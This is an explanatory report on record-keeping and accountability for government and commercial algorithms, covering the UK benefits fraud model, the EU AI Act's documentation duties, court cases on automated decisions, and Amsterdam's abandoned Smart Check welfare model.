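Some secrecy about a fraud model is sensible. If fraudsters learned that the model looked for several requests from one address, they could use different addresses. A list of the model's inputs, their weights and the exact cut-off could show them how to avoid detection, while an honest applicant would have little use for most of it.

A version number or a description of which groups were scarce in the training data seems much less useful to a fraudster. The scale of use might help someone estimate the odds of a check, but DWP's ratios already show that these are low for most age groups. Publishing precision by group seems to add little risk, because it concerns what happens after a referral. DWP must already have calculated it to produce the ratios.

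DWP blacked out the age and nationality results in the 2024 analysis to stop people from gaming the system, then published detailed results a year later. A fraudster using false details could now pose as a UK national aged 35 to 44. Either the risk was smaller than officials first thought, or they decided that the public interest outweighed it. Evidence on whether fraudsters changed their behaviour after July 2025 would help show which information needs protection.

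*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, says that DWP now withholds some information it had previously disclosed. It also says that DWP treats even the names of coding languages as sensitive and went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

Confidential inspection is one way to examine material too sensitive to publish. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU and certain other European citizens in the UK after Brexit, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. It visited DWP and discussed classified information. In August, IMA announced in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it had closed the inquiry without further action. DWP had satisfied it that the model did not use nationality "or similar"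 as a risk factor and that there were effective safeguards against bias.

This inspection answered a question the published records had left open. But a model can produce a disparity by nationality without using nationality, and DWP's figures show that this one did. The IMA also concluded that the citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage. That could be true if the higher referral rate mainly affected people from other countries, but DWP published only one figure for all non-UK nationals, and the IMA's summary gives no separate figure for Europeans.

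The IMA also drew on DWP's fairness assessment and register entry, so part of its reassurance rests on the same incomplete documents that made an inspection useful. A future inspector could ask for the number of referrals, repeat the calculations for each group and publish the results without revealing the model's inputs. It could also say which tests it ran, which would give the public a better reason to trust its conclusion.

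### The register as a whole

Ministers introduced the recording standard in 2021, but few public bodies published records until the government made it mandatory across departments in 2024. Trendall counted 125 records in April 2026, including twelve from DWP. All but nine of the 125 had been released since the start of 2025.

Government guidance requires departments to publish records, but this is not yet a legal duty. Someone who thinks a department has misused a freedom of information exemption can complain and seek enforcement, but Selman points out that they can't do this for the register, even though departments rely on the same exemptions there. A citizen could make a freedom of information request for the 17 withheld answers about the benefits model and challenge a refusal. That takes time and only works for algorithms the citizen already knows about.

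The Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud*. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*, the committee noted that the register had grown from 33 records at the time of an earlier report to 125, but only 11 mentioned fraud. The technology department, which runs the standard, told MPs it knew that some expected records were missing. Computer Weekly reports that the committee wanted the department to do more to make public bodies comply.

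DWP had planned to publish an "effectiveness assessment" in 2026 with details of the model's retraining. Its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by Parliament on 3 September, concerns that assessment. To show whether retraining worked, DWP would need to give each group's referral rate and precision under the old and new versions, with the number of requests behind each figure.

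In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked for some of these figures: how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. Its statement may be accurate, because the advances model refers requests to an employee who checks them before payment. But DWP evidently has some of the data, and it could have provided the figures for those checks and explained how they differ from fraud investigations.

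DWP is now testing an AI model for a much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. The model would help choose which existing Universal Credit claims staff check for incorrect payments. The NAO says DWP had reviewed 1.15 million claims under the programme by March 2025 and expects it to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, as they do for advances. Before expanding the trial, DWP could publish the number and precision of referrals for each group, and collect enough equality data to test characteristics other than age.

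## What must organisations record by law, and who answers when they have not?

British departments publish records of their algorithms under a government policy, not a statute. The European Union has written documentation duties into law, but most do not yet apply. Canada and the United States rely mainly on instructions to their own agencies. People who believe an AI system has wronged them have therefore had to use older laws on equality, privacy and data protection. Judges have had to decide what follows when an organisation has no records.

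### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives different duties to the provider of a system and its deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A city that buys a chatbot is a deployer, and if it builds its own, it is also a provider.

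Most of the documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, welfare benefits, credit, policing and migration, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

| Record | Who makes or keeps it | What it covers | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Provider | Where the data came from, how the provider prepared it, checks for bias and gaps | Regulators, through the technical documentation |
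| Technical documentation | Provider | Purpose, design, testing, risks, changes | Regulators, and certifying bodies where the law involves them |
| Logs | The system records events; provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | What happened while the system was running | Regulators, on request |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Intended purpose, accuracy, limits, human oversight | Deployers; also the public for most Annex III systems |
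| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Who could suffer harm, how, and what the deployer will do about it | Regulators; the public sees a summary from most public bodies |
| EU database entry | Provider, and public bodies that use the system | What the system is for and who is responsible for it | The public, except for policing, migration and border systems |

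The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation and covers many of the gaps that researchers and auditors have found. The provider must record what the system is designed to optimise for, so the maker of the American hospital software would have had to record that it predicted cost. The provider must also give the reasons for its main design choices, describe how it obtained and labelled the data, and state how accurate the system is for specific groups. The people responsible for the tests must sign and date the reports. However, the list doesn't expressly require the number of people in each group or the uncertainty in each result, so a provider might still report an accuracy figure based on ten people.

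Providers must have the documentation ready before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. Providers must keep the file for ten years, but the minimum for logs is only six months. A benefits office that kept its logs for just six months might be unable to show how its model had treated people two years earlier.

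A regulator may never read the technical file. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need assessment by an outside body before sale. The supplier of a hiring model checks its own compliance, and a regulator may ask for the evidence later, perhaps only after a complaint.

The employer that buys the model receives the instructions instead. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must give the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider could hold separate results for men and women in its technical file and argue that employers don't need them. Most Annex III systems' instructions also go into the public database, so leaving the results out would keep them from journalists and job applicants too.

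Public bodies have to register their use of Annex III systems, but private employers do not. Private employers also generally don't have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, even if they use a model to reject thousands of applicants. A benefits office does have to assess these effects. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, it must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints, then send the completed assessment to the regulator. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that this duty is a minimum, so national governments may demand more rigorous assessments from public bodies.

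A provider can also decide that a system for one of the listed uses poses too little risk to count as high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the field in which providers summarised their grounds for the decision. The public now sees only which exception the provider relied on, although regulators can ask for the full reasoning. This makes it harder for outsiders to spot the kind of generous self-rating that auditors suspected in the Netherlands.

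The European Commission's *Article 49* puts entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries also contain less information. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the omitted fields, which include the description of the system's inputs and logic, the instructions and the summary of the rights assessment. The exemption covers whole areas of government, whether or not publishing a particular answer would help anyone evade detection.

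### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. Technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so the EU postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already in use get more time, and some may never have to comply. A hiring model first sold before December 2027 will be exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption spares companies from reconstructing old records, but it also gives them a reason to launch products before the deadline and possibly to avoid a redesign that would reduce bias.

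The amendment did not postpone the articles on registration or the right to an explanation, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so neither is likely to have much effect before then.

Since July 2026, the Act has allowed more organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct serious bias. Previously, it allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. It now also allows deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and record why it was necessary.

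The new permission doesn't require anyone to test for bias. Organisations that do must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends. An auditor may then be unable to repeat the test, so the organisation needs to keep a good record of the method and results.

### Is OxRec an AI system?

These duties apply only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Dutch probation service argued that OxRec was not an AI system because it does not keep learning while officers use it. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid replied that the definition does not require a system to keep learning. Bijlsma and colleagues agree, and point out that most machine-learning systems stay fixed after training.

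The harder question is whether OxRec infers anything. The inspectors concluded that it does, because its developers used past cases to calculate how much weight to give each characteristic. They treated the probation service's three tools for sex offenders differently because people had devised the scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues are not convinced by this distinction. To them, the exception for rules made by people seems meant for simple software, such as a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month, whereas the three tools also draw on statistical research.

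Technical complexity doesn't settle the question either. Spam filters often use a method about as simple as OxRec's, which computer scientists usually call machine learning, while criminologists may call a similar method statistics. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission reads the definition fairly broadly. This could cover a great deal of ordinary statistics in medicine, education and finance, although only some of it would count as high-risk. A narrow reading could exclude scores that affect whether someone goes to prison. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice between the two readings to the EU Court of Justice.

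If the inspectors are right, OxRec is high-risk and must meet most of the requirements by August 2030. It resembles the banned practice of predicting crime solely by profiling people, but the Act allows it because an officer makes the final assessment. If the probation service is right, it does not have to produce any of the Act's records for OxRec, though data protection law would still require the impact assessment that the service never wrote for its algorithms. The swapped formulas would have produced the same wrong scores either way.

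### Rules in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, avoids much of this argument because it covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in certain decisions, including simple rules and regression. Before a federal department starts using such a system, it must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decisions it supports. The score places the system in one of four impact levels.

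Departments can lower a system's risk score by describing safeguards. If they earn at least 80% of the points available for these, the government deducts 15% from the score. A system with a risk score of 58% would then drop to about 49%, and from level three to level two. At level three, an official must make the final decision, but at level two the system can decide by itself. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but a department's own answers about them can remove the requirement for a human decision, which is one of the most important safeguards. Publication at least gives outsiders a chance to question those answers.

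The main US rules for federal agencies come from a White House memorandum of April 2025. For each high-impact system, the agency's impact assessment must cover the expected benefits, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the results of an independent review. Someone must also formally accept the remaining risk, which gives an auditor a person to question. However, because the memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, a later administration can change it, and people outside government generally can't sue an agency for ignoring it.

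A more specific US federal rule, finalised in the winter of 2023–24, requires developers of certified electronic health records to give hospitals information about the predictive models they supply. The 31 items include the model's intended use, its training data, how the developer tested it, and measures of its validity and fairness. Developers had to comply from January 2025. A hospital considering a tool like the Epic Sepsis Model could use this information to ask whether the developer tested it on patients like its own.

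In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements, often called model cards, as part of a wider plan to cut regulation. Developers would save work, and hospitals could still ask for the information in their contracts. A large hospital group may have enough bargaining power to get it, but a small rural hospital may not, and it is also less likely to have specialists who could test the model.

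### How responsibility gets lost

When many people each contribute a little to a harmful result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In the benefits office, one company might supply the data, another train the model and a third adapt it for the office. A manager then sets the cut-off, and a caseworker stops a payment. If honest applicants in Group B face four times as many false flags as those in Group A, the supplier can blame the manager's cut-off, and the office can say it relied on the supplier's tests.

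Either explanation could be true. To find out, an investigator needs the supplier's results by group, the version history and a record of who chose the cut-off and why. Without these records, each party can give a plausible account that nobody can disprove.

The applicant has even less information, because she knows only what happened to her. A letter asking for more evidence looks the same whether the model flags 5% or 20% of honest people in her group. To prove a pattern, she would need the outcomes of many other applicants, which the office may have withheld or never recorded by group. She may not know a model was involved. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them.

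The Act also has rules meant to stop companies from passing responsibility to one another. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs, with an exception for some open-source tools. The 2026 amendment made it possible to fine companies that breach this duty. That could help a vendor whose product relies on another company's model, but it would not give the vendor's customers a right to see the information. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

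A claim can survive in court even when one company supplies a score or software and another uses it to make decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the agency could have refused to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank wouldn't have known how the score was calculated. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, could pursue a discrimination claim against the software supplier Workday because it may have acted as the employers' agent.

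### Police cameras and secret risk models

The British case Bridges v South Wales Police shows that a public body can lose in court for having no evidence about bias, even if nobody proves that its system is biased. The police force used cameras in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people it was looking for. Ed Bridges, a local resident, challenged this in court. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had broken the law in three ways. It had left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, its data protection impact assessment was deficient, and it had not met the public sector equality duty.

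That duty requires public bodies to give proper thought to avoiding discrimination. The force had never checked, directly or through an independent test, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. A witness from the manufacturer said that the training data included a wide range of faces, but the company would not release the details because they were commercially confidential. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty to a supplier.

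A police officer had analysed the system's alerts by sex and ethnicity. But to work out how often it wrongly flagged people in each group, the force also needed to know how many people in each group had walked past the cameras. To protect privacy, the software almost immediately deleted the images of anyone who didn't match. The court accepted that this information was unavailable, but did not accept that this excused the force from testing the software. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested a later version with volunteers. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at stricter settings, but found one at looser settings.

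The missing record in Bridges was an independent test of bias. The court declared the police force's use of the cameras unlawful. The manufacturer was not a party to the case, and anyone the cameras had wrongly flagged would have needed to bring a separate claim.

Six months earlier, the District Court of The Hague had ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. The law behind SyRI allowed public bodies to combine 17 categories of data, including people's work, debts, housing and benefits. A risk model then picked out people who might deserve investigation. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers challenged the law.

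The government kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also said that SyRI simply compared data and did not use a complex self-learning method, but the court could not verify this. The court also noted that the government's use of SyRI in deprived neighbourhoods created a risk of discrimination, and that nobody could check whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. People did not automatically find out that the system had processed their data.

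The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government lost the legal basis for SyRI and did not appeal. People in the affected neighbourhoods had already had their data searched, and they did not learn from the judgment whether the model had treated them fairly.

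These two cases give public bodies a strong reason to obtain evidence before they use a system. But both claimants had help from organisations that could afford long proceedings, and both challenged a public body under laws that required it to justify its conduct. An individual who suspects a private company of bias will usually find such a challenge harder.

### An explanation refused as a trade secret

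In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a person known in court as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. An Austrian court found that the company had not explained this properly, but the city of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce the ruling. A second court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

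In February 2025, the Court ruled that a company must explain, in a form people can understand, the procedure and principles it actually used to turn their personal data into the result. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling someone how different data about them would have changed the result could be.

The Court also rejected an automatic exemption for trade secrets. A company that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much to disclose. This is stricter than the UK government's handling of its benefit fraud model, where the department itself decided which fields to withhold from the register.

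The missing record here was a usable explanation, and CK bore the consequences, losing the contract and then spending years in proceedings over a small monthly payment. Such a burden could discourage most people. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing the reasons for it. The AI Act will add a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main reasons for that decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

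An explanation of one decision can reveal a factual error, such as someone else's debt on CK's file, but probably not a pattern across decisions. CK might learn that a different address would have led to approval. But CK would need the company's results by group to learn whether it rejects foreign residents more often than Austrians with the same payment record.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

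In the most serious of the four cases, the Dutch tax administration demanded complete records from citizens but couldn't account for its own actions. For more than a decade, it wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back. A missing receipt for a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of tens of thousands.

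From 2013, the tax administration also used a risk model to choose applications for closer checks. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the riskiest applications received no information about why the model had selected those applications. They couldn't tell a parent the reason or judge whether it was a good one.

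When parents later asked for their files, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote a memo advising that the administration had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

Perfect documentation of the model would not have prevented most of this. The harsh repayment rules came from legislation and from how officials and judges interpreted it, and the country's highest administrative court kept its strict interpretation until October 2019. Investigators also targeted some groups of parents without using the model. Better records would mainly have helped parents, judges and members of parliament discover sooner how the administration chose people and why it rejected their evidence.

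Parents bore the worst consequences. Many lost their savings or homes, and some saw their relationships break down under the strain. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and spent billions of euros on compensation and other help. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors decided that same month not to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax administration had immunity as part of the state. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but taxpayers ultimately bear that fine.

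### Who should have to prove what?

The person who brings a claim usually has to prove it. If the benefits office never measured false flags by group, that failure could help it win. One remedy is to shift the burden of proof, so that an organisation without records has to show that it did not discriminate.

Under EU equality law, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. In the 1989 Danfoss case, women at a Danish company could show that they earned less than men on average, but the pay system was too opaque for them to find out why. The EU Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system was fair. The women still needed pay figures for a fairly large number of employees, and job applicants and benefit claimants seldom have comparable figures.

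Galina Meister had no such figures when a German company twice rejected her for a job that matched her qualifications. The company would not tell her whether it had hired someone else or what criteria it had used. In 2012, the Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could treat the refusal as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. The ruling gives judges some freedom to draw conclusions from missing or withheld evidence but does not require it.

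American hiring guidelines from 1978, the source of the four-fifths test, let enforcement agencies infer that a selection process has an adverse impact if the employer failed to keep the required data and a group is underrepresented in the job. This is a useful precedent for AI because the inference requires both a failure to keep required records and some independent sign of a problem.

The childcare case shows how the burden of proof can shift in practice. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how the tax administration had treated parents of different origins, using data from the national statistics office that a parent could not have assembled alone. It found that parents with a foreign background were more likely to face extra checks. The institute considered this enough to presume discrimination, so the tax administration would have to prove otherwise in individual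 complaints.

The EU has gone further for defective products. Under a directive that countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, courts will presume a product, including software, was defective if the company fails to produce relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. The claimant must first present a plausible case. But the directive covers harms such as injury, property damage and data loss, and does not compensate someone simply for losing a job because of a biased model. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive with a similar presumption for companies that withheld evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

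Opponents of such rules object that keeping records takes time and money. Verma and colleagues report that developers who work on several projects at once often regard documentation as time-consuming and unnecessary. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. According to the 2026 amendment, the burden proved heavier than expected, partly because standards were late.

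These costs matter most to small companies, which may also fear losing a lawsuit over an innocent gap in their records. A rule that treated every missing document as proof of discrimination would be unfair, and might encourage companies to produce a lot of paperwork that nobody reads.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. The burden would shift only if the law already required the record and the claimant could point to some other sign of a problem, such as a disparity in published figures or a cluster of similar complaints. The organisation could then defend itself with new evidence. For instance, the benefits office could run its model on a random sample of past applications, have staff check them carefully and compare the false positive rates. That could cost more than keeping the results in the first place, but an office that had treated people fairly would have a way to prove it.

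Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, because a company can show its evidence to a judge without publishing it, as the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires. A supplier may reasonably worry that a competitor will learn something during a lawsuit, but courts can limit who reads the file. If the supplier still refuses to show the evidence, the customer that chose the system could more easily have insisted on access, when it signed the contract, than the person it rejected.

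An organisation may lack group data because the law required it to delete the data to protect people's privacy, as could happen under the AI Act's new rules on bias testing. Presuming discrimination from that deletion would be unfair. A court could instead ask for the dated test report, showing the number of people in each group and the error rates. The organisation can keep this report after deleting the personal details.

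## Does better documentation change what organisations do?

Documentation laws are based on the assumption that organisations act differently when they have to keep records. The designers of the documents hoped so too. Gebru and colleagues, for example, wrote that datasheets could help to mitigate unwanted bias in machine-learning systems. Researchers have since tested whether documents help engineers notice problems and whether they attract users, and the British government has looked at public trust. None of these studies measured whether any system became less biased.

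### Noticing a problem

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning practitioners and students a project with several ethical problems. A jewellery chain wanted to detect faces in its shops' security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Each participant received 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that about 89% showed white people and 71% showed men. Eleven participants, selected at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone had about 25 minutes to plan the project while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them and asked about ethics only at the end.

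Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time. Boyd's breakdown by issue also shows a much smaller gap for bias in the training data, which five people with a datasheet and four without raised unprompted. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests about racism and policing, so many participants may already have been thinking about bias.

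Looking at the data did not make up for the lack of a datasheet. One participant without a datasheet knew of Joy Buolamwini's work on bias in facial recognition, but still judged the photographs "almost uniformly distributed" after opening them.

When Boyd finally asked about ethical or legal issues, all but one person named at least one. That person had a datasheet but had not opened it. Asking the question in a planning meeting might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with far less work. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people may get used to answering "no" on a standard form.

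Four participants considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. This is the closest the experiment came to measuring a decision, though nobody had to persuade a manager or pay for new photographs. Noticing the imbalance did not always lead to a sensible remedy. One participant without a datasheet planned to write software to darken the skin of people in the existing pictures.

### Downloads and public trust

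Liang and colleagues tested whether a good model card makes people more likely to use a model. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a very short one, and a team member who worked for Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each. The researchers tracked weekly downloads for three weeks before and after adding the cards, and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

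Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and it would have affected the comparison models too. A larger trial is needed to establish whether cards increase downloads.

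Downloads are a poor measure of a model card's value, because a card that discloses a model's flaws should persuade some people not to use it. The smile detector that Mitchell and colleagues documented, for example, had a high error rate for older men.

Trust is a weak measure for the same reason. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of British public opinion, found that publishing records of government algorithms could slightly increase understanding and trust, but that most people had little interest in the subject. Participants expected journalists and researchers to read the records for them and raise any concerns. If those readers find that a fraud model wrongly flags older people, the public has good reason to trust the model less.

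In March 2026, the Government Digital Service analysed the UK's published records to assess how well they increase public understanding and trust. Its roadmap mentions "insights" for future policy but gives no findings. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 account of the UK standard, counts the records and describes plans to improve the template, but does not report whether the records affect readers. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask readers what they understood and believed, as well as analyse the records.

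A government could test how documentation affects bias by requiring randomly chosen teams to complete a datasheet and submit results by group before release, while other teams follow their usual process. Independent testers would then measure the error rates of every finished system. The trial would need many teams, because systems differ widely in purpose and difficulty.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

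Amsterdam's welfare department provides the best-documented example of group tests influencing a real decision. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers normally made that choice. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. They found nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city hoped the model would send them fewer cases, and that a larger share would merit investigation.

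The city was unusually open about the project. When Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, requested the code and documents, it received them immediately (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the officials and their critics.

Smart Check scored applicants on 15 details, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. The city left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which could act as a proxy for ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Before the live pilot, it ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had investigators recheck those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

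The city also had to decide which measure of fairness mattered most. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model show how much the results depended on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
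| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but their false positive rate was 70% higher. The city's measure gave a smaller gap because about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data supposedly merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, so a smaller share of them could be wrongly flagged. By precision, the model treated non-Dutch applicants better. The city admitted that its staff's judgements of who merited investigation were subjective.

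To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had merited investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among people who had not merited investigation. In tests before the pilot, this almost closed the gap between the two groups. But in the 2023 live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, bias appeared in the opposite direction.

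| Who or what chose the applications | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding cases that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias reversed.

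Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%, so chance may have contributed. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to test and refine the model.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The group results mattered to that decision, though the model's poor performance and the memory of the childcare benefits scandal probably made it easier. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

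Stopping the pilot did not make welfare checks fair. The city returned to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. It promised a report on human bias but repeatedly postponed it. The city knew about that bias only because it had compared the pilot with caseworkers.

Even this project left gaps in its records. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall picture was the same.

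The public record of Smart Check is worse. Its entry in the national register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, shows that the model is out of use and that the city assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff. The city found the opposite, but the entry has no results from the pilot, so it would mislead citizens who relied on it.

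### Paperwork, power and cost

Amsterdam's data protection officer, a privacy commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought it had followed all the recommended steps but that the idea was wrong from the start. He objected to using people's past behaviour to judge what they would do next, and warned that correcting for nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, worried that the many protocols hid political questions, such as whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all.

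They had a point about the approvals, which did not prevent a biased pilot. But the live test produced evidence against the model, and officials acted on it. Paperwork is most likely to replace scrutiny when a completed form is enough to let a project proceed. A test that could stop the project is harder to treat as a formality, although it can't answer IJmker's question about profiling. Elected councillors should settle that question before the city pays for a model, but Amsterdam told its council about Smart Check only in the month it had planned to start the pilot.

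*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that seeing inside a system is not the same as having power over it. For example, Amsterdam city staff showed their plans in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients. The committee's comments persuaded staff to use fewer details about applicants and to leave out age. But when the committee called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the city continued it.

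The records gave the committee enough information to object, but it had no right to a decision on its objections. One remedy is to give it that right, for example by requiring elected councillors to vote on any project it opposes. Withholding the plans would have left its members with even less influence. Information can also help people without formal power in other ways. In the case of the UK fraud model, a charity's freedom of information request produced the first substantial public evidence of disparities.

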